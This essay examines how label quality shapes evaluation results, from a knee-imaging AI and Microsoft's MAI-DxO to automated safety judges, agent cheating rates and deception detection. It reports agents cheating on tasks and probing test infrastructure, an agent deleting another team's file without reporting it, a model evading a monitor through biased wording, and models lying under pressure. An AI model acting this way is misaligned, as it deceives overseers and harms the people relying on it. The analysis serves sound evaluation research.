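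A radiologist and two radiology trainees then regraded all 50 images without seeing the repository's labels or the AI's answers. They discussed every image on which their grades did not all clearly point the same way, and called 23 doubtful. Of the 25 knees that the repository called healthy, they moved 14 to doubtful and 5 to diseased. Of the 25 that it called diseased, they moved 9 to doubtful and none to healthy. This left 27 clear cases, 21 diseased and 6 healthy.

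AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository's labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the panel's labels on the 27 clear cases. The table compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI. An odds ratio above 1 means the AI helped.

| Labels | Images scored | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
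| Repository | 27 that the panel found clear | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | 23 that the panel found doubtful | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the two sets of labels give nearly the same result. The repository's labels show a larger benefit overall because they also cover the 23 doubtful images. On those images, students switched to the repository's label 116 times after seeing the AI's answer, and away from it 26 times. The AI was trained on the repository's labels and gave the same label on 15 of the 23, so students who followed its advice tended to gain points whether or not the repository's label was right.

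The AI may still have been useful. On the clear images, judged by the panel's labels, the students corrected 61 mistakes and made 40 new ones after seeing its answer, a small benefit that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The main analysis of these images also leaves room for a larger effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.45. The students' higher accuracy on the clear images is not impressive, because someone who called all of those knees diseased would have scored 77.8%.

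The panel's labels may also be no better than the repository's. Before their discussion, the three readers had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on whether the knee was diseased. Their grades were higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have been stricter. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the panel as a competing standard. The panel did regrade every image, which avoided the bias of re-examining only the disputed ones.

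Other findings changed even more with the choice of labels, although the students' answers stayed the same. The researchers examined which of the AI's mistakes students tended to accept. When doubtful knees were counted as healthy, students had accepted 354 mistakes, of which 247 were false alarms. When the same knees were counted as diseased, students had accepted 533 mistakes, all of them missed disease. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the repository's labels, but by the panel's labels they were slightly more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.

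### What counted as correct in the MAI-DxO study

In Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. *Science* published a study of it in October 2026, and *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the main results. The system was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

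For the journal cases, the correct answer was the diagnosis in the published article. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used OpenAI's language model o3 to compare each diagnosis with the published one and score it from 1 to 5, using criteria that physicians had written. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 4 meant that the core disease was right and that a missing detail would hardly change the patient's treatment. The benchmark's public page, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), describes the same scale and threshold.

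This reference is stronger than most in the tooth-root studies. The cases come from conferences where doctors discuss a patient, and further tests, often of tissue, have usually confirmed the diagnosis. The published diagnosis also did not depend on MAI-DxO's answer, so there is no incorporation bias at that step.

The automated judge may have made errors, especially since it ran on o3, as did the best-known version of MAI-DxO in 2025. A model might be too generous to reasoning that resembles its own. To check this, the company's physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge on 5 of the 112, and in 4 of those they thought it had been too strict. A check by independent physicians would have been more convincing, but errors on this scale could not explain the system's 47-point lead over doctors.

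The way test results were supplied may also introduce bias. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, had the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and released a result only when a doctor or the AI asked for it. If someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Nori and colleagues did this because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was a wrong turn. But the generated results had to fit the rest of the case, so they may support the published diagnosis even if it was wrong. This reverses the direction of incorporation bias, because the reference helps shape the evidence the system receives.

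Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded after discussion that none revealed the diagnosis. The human doctors used the same gatekeeper, so they could have received hints too, although whoever ordered more tests could have received more hints.

The selection of cases resembles partial verification. A patient becomes one of these journal cases only if doctors eventually reach a diagnosis worth publishing, so people who turn out to be healthy, or whose illness is never explained, are mostly absent. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a rare disease in someone who has nothing seriously wrong. The comparison with doctors is also limited because the doctors in the study were generalists, and hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists.

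The emergency cases are probably closer to everyday practice, but their reference may be weaker. Nori and colleagues describe them as anonymised hospital records that resemble discharge summaries. If the correct answer is the diagnosis the hospital's doctors recorded, the 80% partly measures agreement with those doctors. The doctors also chose which tests to run, so a disease they never considered may have left no trace in the record. MAI-DxO would then lose credit for correctly naming it. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are now studying the system with real patients. This could help if the researchers follow those patients long enough to discover which original diagnoses were wrong.

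## Labels of harm and the safety claims built on them

Doctors can follow a patient and eventually learn whether the first diagnosis was right, but safety evaluators usually test a chatbot before anyone has acted on what it says, so they seldom learn whether its responses lead to harm. They rely instead on a harmful-response rate, the share of responses that a person or program labelled harmful.

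To produce this rate, evaluators collect requests for harmful help, send them to the chatbot and have a judge label each response. One test can generate many thousands of responses, so the judge is usually another language model. Its developers have compared its labels with those of human labellers. To test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, evaluators often try each request many times and typically report the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one response.

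Whether a response counts as harmful depends on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, had people score responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. The labellers judged whether the chatbot had gone along with the request, not whether its advice would work. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests that mix languages, counted a response as unsafe only if it contained practically useful help. Instructions that would fail in practice are therefore harmful by the first definition but may not be by the second.

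Counting refusals doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Zhou's conditions, the chatbot refused 84.7% of the requests and gave unsafe help in 11.6% of its responses. At least 3.7% of the responses were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe help, for example because the chatbot tried to help but said nothing useful.

The rate also covers only the requests that passed the evaluators' own checks. Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 harmful requests, 20 of them about chemical or biological harm. A language model had to confirm that each translation kept the original meaning, but it returned an empty reply for many of those 20. Only 3 of them reached the analysis, so the published rates contain almost no information about the category many people would worry about most.

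### How far people agree about harm

Four datasets from 2026 report how often two people gave the same item the same label:

| What people labelled | Choices | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 chatbot responses to harmful requests | Unsafe or not | 99.5% | 0.963 |
| 158 actions by AI agents operating a phone | Safe, unsafe or nothing useful | 86.1% | 0.781 |
| 27,819 requests and answers, some with images | Allow, warn, review or refuse | 85.5% | 0.755 |
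| User prompts chosen because a classifier was unsure of them | Harmful or safe | – | 0.55 |

The first row comes from Zhou and colleagues. Their two annotators disagreed about one response, excluding two that an annotator had marked as uncertain. The researchers sampled responses at random within each combination of chatbot and language mix, and most were harmless, so the sample contained few hard cases. It also contained only about 15 unsafe responses, so each further disagreement would have lowered kappa by about 0.04.

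The last row comes from *Paved with True Intents* (2026), in which Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues looked for hard cases. They trained a classifier on an existing safety dataset and kept the prompts to which it gave a 35–65% chance of being harmful. In the original dataset, 70% of these prompts were marked as written to mislead a safety system. The annotators had to work out what the user wanted from the prompt alone, whereas Zhou's annotators could see the chatbot's response.

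The new labels matched the original dataset's labels on 72% of the prompts. If harmful and safe prompts were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that the new annotators matched one another about 78% of the time. In that case, they agreed with the old labels nearly as often as they agreed with one another, so the mismatch does not show that 28% of the original labels were wrong.

Annotators given more options have more ways to disagree. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) asked annotators what an assistant should do about a request or a draft answer. If a user asks for the way to the elevator and sends a photo that shows a fire, one annotator might want the assistant to warn the user and point to a safe exit, while another might want it to refuse. Both see the same danger, so a label of "unsafe" would hide their disagreement about the response. To settle such disputes,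 a senior adjudicator and a language model each proposed an answer, and three people who had not labelled the item voted without knowing who had made which proposal.

Borderline items don't always produce much more disagreement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts classified what phone-operating agents did at risky moments, such as when a screen asked for a payment. They agreed on 86.1% of representative actions and 85.0% of borderline ones. Each case came with a written rule about what the agent could do without asking the user, which probably helped them agree. But there were only 40 borderline actions, so the result is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 94%.

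Researchers can also raise the apparent quality of labels by discarding disputed items. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, uses gold labels from five language models and includes only items on which at least four of them agreed. When people later labelled a sample of these items, they agreed with the gold labels 81.6% of the time on average, so the filter had not removed all the items on which people disagreed with the models.

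These figures may not hold from one test to another. A kappa of 0.96 on ordinary responses is little evidence of similar agreement on a test made of disguised requests, and the same is true of an automated judge's accuracy.

### Judges that scored near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, released in March 2026, tested this with 100 harmful requests from the widely used HarmBench set. The researchers collected responses from four open-weight language models, using five methods of testing their safeguards. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful.

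The researchers then ran four other safety judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful and half harmless according to the human labels. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time. Three of the judges were right between 51% and 59% of the time overall. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. For requests that made no attempt to get around the safeguards, HarmBench's own judge was right on about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

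Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. On Llama's responses, one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the testing method.

Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either. The researchers measured agreement with a score that is 1 when all the judges give the same verdict and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the requests the score was close to 1, yet the judges consistently contradicted the human labels, so an evaluator who treated a unanimous vote as confirmation would have been most confident about some of the worst labels. The researchers also checked how each judge did on responses that the other three had got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have been the same as usual, but for three of the four judges it fell to between 17% and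 30%.

The judge's errors could change which testing method appeared most effective. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. The method that had ranked first fell to last. It made far more attempts per request than the others, which gave the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one after seeing 1,000 harmless responses.

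### The human labels in the audit

People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the audit has the verification bias familiar from medical studies, which affects what "near chance" means. Because StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the balanced set, it would score exactly 50% on that set even if it had been right about nearly everything it screened. The four judges that the researchers tested are different models, but any judge that makes mistakes similar to StrongREJECT's will also score close to 50%.

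Suppose StrongREJECT screens 10,000 responses and flags 500. A second judge correctly passes the other 9,500, which are all refusals, but is right on only half of the 500. Its overall accuracy is still 97.5%. The high agreement developers reported for their judges and the audit's poor results can therefore both be correct.

The audit's result still matters for safety testing because evaluators count flagged responses, and a judge's 9,500 correct verdicts on refusals don't make those flags trustworthy. But the finding covers only responses that one judge already considered harmful, so the paper's statement that judges perform like a coin flip in adversarial evaluations is too broad.

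The human labels seem fairly reliable, although the evidence is thin. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired workers through Labelbox to label the other 4,272. The workers had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their judgments about whether a response was harmful. If about a fifth of those responses were harmful, 95% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85. Ninety is a small sample, and the check would miss any mistakes that the workers and the researchers both made.

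Label mistakes unrelated to the judges' own mistakes can't explain the judges' poor scores. Even if a tenth of the human labels on the balanced set were wrong, a judge that was right 80% of the time would still have scored 74%.

A more awkward problem is that the March version contradicts itself about how many responses were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Either the percentages or the counts are the wrong way round. (It also gives the total as 6,442 in one place, which must be a misprint, since the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

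The counts must be correct, and the harmful share can't be 78%, because the paper says that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. The top three scores, which count as harmful, therefore can't make up more than 60% of the total. According to the human labels, about four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

### Correcting a harm rate

Evaluators can correct a judged rate if they know the judge's precision and its recall, or sensitivity. There are two ways to count the responses that are both flagged and harmful:

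flagged responses × precision = harmful responses × recall

Dividing both sides by the recall and by the total number of responses gives

true rate = judged rate × precision / recall

The review panel from earlier flagged 1.89% of 1,000 responses, with a precision of 47.6% and a recall of 90%. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall gives 1.89% × 0.476 / 0.90, or 1%, which is the true rate.

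*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for the precision of its judge, StrongREJECT, but not for the judge's recall. It couldn't measure recall because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had not flagged as harmful. Leaving recall out of the formula means assuming that the judge missed no harmful responses, so the corrected rate is the lowest one compatible with the measured precision.

Suppose a judge flags 10% of responses as harmful and its precision is 22%. Then at least 2.2% of all responses are harmful. If the judge flags 90% of the harmful responses, the true rate is 2.4%. If it flags only 20% of them, the true rate is 11%, which is higher than the uncorrected rate of 10%.

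The researchers didn't pay people to read the unflagged responses because most were refusals or irrelevant text, and reading them would have used up the budget. Since so few of these responses were likely to be harmful, the judge's recall was probably higher than 20%. But rare misses add up when there are many unflagged responses. If 1% of the unflagged 90% were harmful, that would add 0.9 percentage points to the 2.2%, and the judge's recall would be 71%.

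Zhou and colleagues avoided this gap by sampling responses whether or not a judge had flagged them. Their published agreement figures imply the following counts for their main judge, with the annotators' settled labels as the reference:

| | People: unsafe | People: not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 14 | 6 |
| Judge passes | 1 | 164 |

The judge flagged 20 of the 185 responses as unsafe, or 10.8%. Its precision was 70% and its recall 93%, so the corrected rate is 8.1%. The recall estimate is based on only 15 unsafe responses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to nearly 100%.

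The fall from first to last in the audit's ranking should be treated with the same caution. The correction assumes that the judge's recall was similar for every testing method, and it multiplies a per-request rate by a per-response precision. If the judge flags ten responses to one request and each has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one is, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, since a request that misleads the judge once may do so repeatedly. The paper recognises the general point and recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. The reversal shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but the corrected one may also be inaccurate.

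The audit also proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain comes from choosing the requests after seeing the results. A test limited to harms that judges recognise easily would also provide little evidence of how well they recognise subtler ones, such as propaganda, which the researchers suspect may be harder to detect than explicit violence.

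### A sceptical argument about safety claims

A sceptic might use these findings to argue that published failure rates can't support claims about safety:

1. A claim that an AI system is safe rests on a measured failure rate.
2. The measured rate depends on labels.
3. The labels are wrong more often than the system is reported to fail.
4. A measurement can't support a claim if its errors are larger than the quantity it measures.

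Therefore, claims that AI systems are safe are unsupported.

Premise 1 leaves out other evidence, such as limits on what a system can access, but many published claims rest on failure rates. Premise 3 is often true. For example, Zhou's main judge disagreed with the human reference on 7 of the 185 responses (3.8%) but flagged only 5 of 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4-mini (0.2%).

These two figures also show that premise 4 is wrong. An error rate of 3.8% doesn't mean that every measured rate could be off by 3.8 points in either direction. That error rate comes from a sample with many more flagged responses, and six of the judge's seven mistakes there were false alarms. The judge flagged only 5 of GPT-5.4-mini's responses, so at most 5 can be false alarms, and the 3.8% rate doesn't carry over. How much label errors matter depends on the kind of error and on what the evaluator is claiming.

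Missed failures are the main threat to a claim that a failure rate is low. False alarms only raise the judged rate, so the true rate is at most the judged rate divided by the judge's recall. If the judge catches at least half of the failures, a judged rate of 0.2% means a true rate of at most 0.4%. For the true rate to be 5% at that same judged rate, the judge would have to miss at least 96% of the failures.

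That is hard to rule out for GPT-5.4-mini. A second judge reviewed the same responses and flagged 19, only one of which the first judge had also flagged. The judges agreed on 99.2% of the responses, but their kappa was 0.08. Either most of the flags were false alarms, or each judge missed nearly everything the other found, or some of both. The 93% recall from the human audit doesn't resolve this, because it is an average over four models and may not hold for one that so rarely gives unsafe help.

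A rate of unsafe actions can also be low for reasons unrelated to safety. In Tang's study, the phone agent AutoGLM 9B took an unsafe action in 9.5% of risky moments, close to the 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of the moments, for example because it tapped the wrong part of the screen. When it did take a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time, compared with 12% for Claude. Perfect labels of harmful outcomes would not have revealed this, because the 9.5% was already an accurate rate across all risky moments, including those in which AutoGLM did nothing useful.

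A claim that one system is safer than another can hold despite large labeling errors if those errors affect both systems alike. In Zhou's pilot study, replacing one judge with another raised the overall share of responses labeled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. The second judge flagged nearly all the responses the first had flagged and many more, as if it had a lower threshold. Yet the main difference in unsafe responses between two ways of translating the requests only fell from 11.5 percentage points to 9.9. In the main study, changing the judge moved the corresponding differences by at most 1.1 points.

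Those comparisons used differently worded requests to the same model. Comparing two models is riskier, since they may write in different styles and a judge may grade one style more accurately. Fiedler's judges ranked the weaker model higher on biology questions, and the accuracy of HarmBench's judge differed between Llama and Gemma.

**A claim that a system has improved** can be wrong even though it compares two versions of the same system, because the change that lowered the measured rate of harm may also have made failures harder to detect. Suppose a judge flags 8% of responses before a round of training and 4% afterwards. If it caught 80% of harmful responses before training but only 40% afterwards, and flagged no harmless ones, the true rate was 10% both times.

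Changes in tone can be enough to affect a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If developers train a chatbot to avoid the judge's flags, it could learn to apologise before giving harmful help, which might make it appear to have improved.

In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the measured improvement is large enough to be convincing. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Its strictest instruction against cheating reduced the measured rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which may be harder to spot. Leaving false alarms aside, missed cases could explain the whole drop only if the audit caught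 nearly four times as large a share of the cheating without the instruction as with it. A smaller drop in detection would mean that the instruction helped less than the figures suggest.

The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too general. A high rate of label errors is a reason to check what kinds of errors they are and whether they differ between the things being compared, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular safety claim lacks support.

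### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

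Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The tracker's overview and Faisal's article define the rate without saying who or what decides that a run counts as cheating. The method could greatly affect the rate. A program can check whether a particular file has disappeared, but somebody has to judge whether an agent defeated the purpose of a task. Checks written in advance may also miss a shortcut the designers didn't expect.

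Other evaluators have found that cheating is easy to miss. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Neither asking the models nor reading their written reasoning identified every case. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to it. In the United States, a centre at NIST, the federal standards agency, used language models to search its test transcripts because it had too many for people to read.

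With the labels' recall unknown, the useful calculation is how the true rates would change under different assumptions. This table assumes no false alarms:

| Model | Reported rate | If labels catch 90% of cheating | If they catch 50% | If they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.9% | 16.0% | 40.0% |

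The labels mark only 0.8% of Astra's runs as cheating, so false alarms can't exceed that share, but the labels could have missed many more cases. If they caught only one case in ten, Astra would have cheated in 8% of its runs. Readers need some assurance that the labels catch a reasonable share of Astra's cheating before they can conclude that it rarely cheats in these scenarios.

The order of the models is harder to overturn. If there are no false alarms, the true rates are 4.1% divided by the recall for Fable and 8.0% divided by the recall for Neon. Fable's true rate is higher only if

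recall for Neon / recall for Fable > 8.0 / 4.1 ≈ 1.95

The share of cheating that the labels catch would have to be about twice as high for Neon as for Fable, for example 80% against less than 41%. To put Astra behind Fable, the share would have to be more than five times as high for Fable as for Astra. A model might escape detection more often because it cheats more subtly or writes less about what it is doing, but a fivefold difference would be large.

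False alarms could also change the order, but only if they were more common for one model. If half of Neon's flagged runs were honest and all of Fable's were real cheating, the two rates would be almost equal. If the labels instead wrongly flagged honest runs equally often for every model, false alarms could account for at most about 0.8 points of each rate, because Astra's entire rate is only about that high. Subtracting 0.8 points leaves 3.3% for Fable and 7.2% for Neon. To reverse the order, the labels would then have to catch 2.2 times as large a share of Neon's cheating as of Fable's, so equal false alarms make a reversal less likely.

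The difference between Fable and Neon could also be due to chance. The confidence intervals are wide, partly because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same 4.1% rate as Fable. If Fable's range is similar, its true rate could be close to Neon's even if every label is correct.

Kouremetis's figures suggest how widely audits of cheating can differ. Earlier reviews of the same cybersecurity benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The Dreadnode audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs in which the model wasn't instructed not to cheat. The reviews covered different models and runs, and the 0.3% is a share of all attempts, including unsuccessful ones, so we can't tell from the gap how many cases the earlier reviewers missed. Newer models may have cheated more. NIST suggests that evaluators who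 can't share their transcripts should at least publish how they reviewed them for cheating. For a comparison as close as the one between Fable and Neon, the most useful addition would be an estimate, for each model, of how much cheating remains in the runs labeled as free of it.

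## Labels of deception and intent

An expert can read a chatbot's reply to judge whether it is harmful, but the text may not show whether it is a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) describes two language models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only the first was trained to have that goal, so the same sentence is a lie from the first model and true from the second. An expert who saw only the two transcripts would have to give them the same label, and one label would be wrong.

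A labeller has to know what a model believes before calling its output a lie, and also what the model is trying to bring about before calling the output strategic deception. Nobody can observe either directly, which makes deception the hardest thing to label in safety evaluation.

### Errors, lies and bluffs

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a backup has finished, when in fact it failed. There are several possibilities:

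- **Error.** The chatbot believes that the backup finished.
- **Falsehood against belief.** The chatbot believes that the backup failed and says otherwise, for whatever reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a knowing falsehood.
- **Conditioned deception.** In training, cheerful status reports earned high ratings, so a question about a backup now sets off a cheerful report. The reply misleads the user, but only out of habit.
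- **Strategic deception.** The chatbot says the backup finished so that the user will stop checking, which serves some aim of its own.

These categories can overlap. A habitual false report may or may not contradict what the chatbot believes. Strategic deception doesn't require a false statement, since "I saw no error messages" could be true and still mislead the user.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow the distinction between habit and strategy from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, is responding to its situation, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will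 think, and would play differently if the opponent thought in another way.

If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing what the other party in a conversation seems to know and checking whether the model changes what it says.

Interpreting the result still requires some idea of the model's beliefs and aims. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals, because we can assume a dog wants food or play and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the aims and the beliefs are uncertain, and in a plain conversation the model takes no actions that could contradict its words. Studying the model's internals might not help either. *A Problem to Solve Before Building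 a Deception Detector* points out that a belief or an aim may not correspond to any single component that a researcher could find.

### Why detectors lack a fair test

A deception detector is a method for predicting when a model is deceiving someone, for example by reading its internal activity. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can yet establish how well such a method works:

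1. To learn whether a detector catches strategic deception, researchers must test it on examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest.
2. They can confidently label an example as strategic deception only if they can rule out that the model acted on reflex, played a role, or said what it had come to believe.
3. They can't rule these out in the examples they have so far.

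Therefore, nobody yet knows whether any detector catches strategic deception.

The conclusion concerns only what researchers can show, so it would hold even if some existing detector worked perfectly. Smith and colleagues support the third premise with cases.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned to hide its reasons or had simply acquired a habit of harsher wording.

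Smith and colleagues take their role-play example from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that aims to separate honesty from accuracy. The model is told to be a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that everything was secure, which the benchmark would label dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When they asked it who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone, although it may not have considered whether the scene was fictional until it was asked.

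A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped as soon as they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. That is plausible, but Gemini may instead have treated the first prompt as a standing order and the second as a game the user could end.

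The first premise is easier to question. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest a test that doesn't require a label for every example. Two equally good players of a bluffing game should each win half the time, so if one of them gets a lie detector and starts winning more, the detector must be supplying useful information. That information might be about the game, though, such as which player has a role that rewards lying.

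### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem, and think each is useful but insufficient.

One approach is to label falsehoods by whether they contradict what the model believes, regardless of its intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly states it, the model says it when given no reason to say otherwise, or the model must have learned it to do well in training. Labellers then don't need to identify the model's aims, but reflexive answers, role-play and changed beliefs are still hard to label.

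If a model that has been playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, whether that is a lie depends on whether the label follows the character's belief or that of the model's usual assistant character, which would disagree. In its experiments on such characters, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the assistant's belief and labels the reply a lie, because users read the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. Someone who wanted to detect an attempt to mislead could reasonably label the same reply as not a lie.

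Even labels based on plain facts can be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, checked a dataset that labels a model as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless settings but incorrectly when the user claims to be building a bioweapon. A model that reviewed the data rejected the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest replies. The reviewer may have made mistakes, but where the official answer is wrong, the reply labeled as a lie may have been true.

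Researchers can instead take labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, labelling the answer deceptive is fairly safe. But this method labels a deceptive answer honest if the chain of thought doesn't mention the deception. A detector could then score well by recognising written mentions of deception, and the test wouldn't reveal that it misses the unwritten cases.

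Researchers can also study models on real tasks, where a model's actions can contradict its statements. For example, an agent might delete a file and then report that it never touched the file. But in realistic settings there are also more possible innocent explanations for such a contradiction, and today's models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.

Some researchers hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues agree that this might happen, but argue that nobody could confirm it without the missing examples of strategic lies, and that a developer would want confirmation before halting a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

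The last workaround is to train a known belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. This doesn't always work, especially if the claim is implausible. Researchers must therefore check whether the model holds the belief, using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking it.

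In a published reply, a researcher who has built tests for lie detectors accepted these obstacles and described progress in the field as slow, but remained optimistic. The researcher argued that, for many factual statements, it is possible to measure whether a model believes them. The researcher also argued that it should be possible to detect when models say things they believe are false, and that this would be valuable even without knowing their intentions.

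This is a good defence of lie detection, but Smith and colleagues' conclusion is about strategic deception. It still stands, because a strategic model can mislead people with true statements. Belief is also easiest to measure for ordinary facts, such as the capital of France. It is much harder to measure when the question is whether a model is lying about its own goals, which is what safety researchers would most like to know.

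### A study of 200,000 labelled examples

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, tried to collect lies that models told of their own accord, without training them to lie. They produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The basic procedure was to:

1. ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief;
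2. ask again under pressure, such as a threat, an assigned role or a user with a strong opinion;
3. treat the second answer as a possible lie if it contradicts the first;
4. challenge the model with a question such as "Are you sure?" and see whether it persists.

In one setting, a model had to choose a chess move after reading that it would be deleted if its playing strength exceeded a limit. In another, the researchers starred the correct option in a series of example questions, then starred a wrong option in a new question. If the model chose the starred option and justified its choice without mentioning the star, they counted this as a lie about its reasoning.

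OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with access to the background information on each case and changed about 25% of them. Many of the original labels in the sycophancy settings, where a user pushes a wrong opinion, were probably wrong because the model's answers varied at random. The original method counted a lie whenever an answer happened to move towards the user's opinion.

The review changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model defends its own earlier output against the evidence. This may reflect a disagreement about the definition of lying more than uncertainty about individual cases, because the reviewer often ruled that this behaviour isn't lying. If it had ruled that way every time, it would have overturned every "lie" label in the category and left the others alone. Replacing yes-or-no labels with coin flips would also change about half of them, but the similar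 rate doesn't mean these labels were random.

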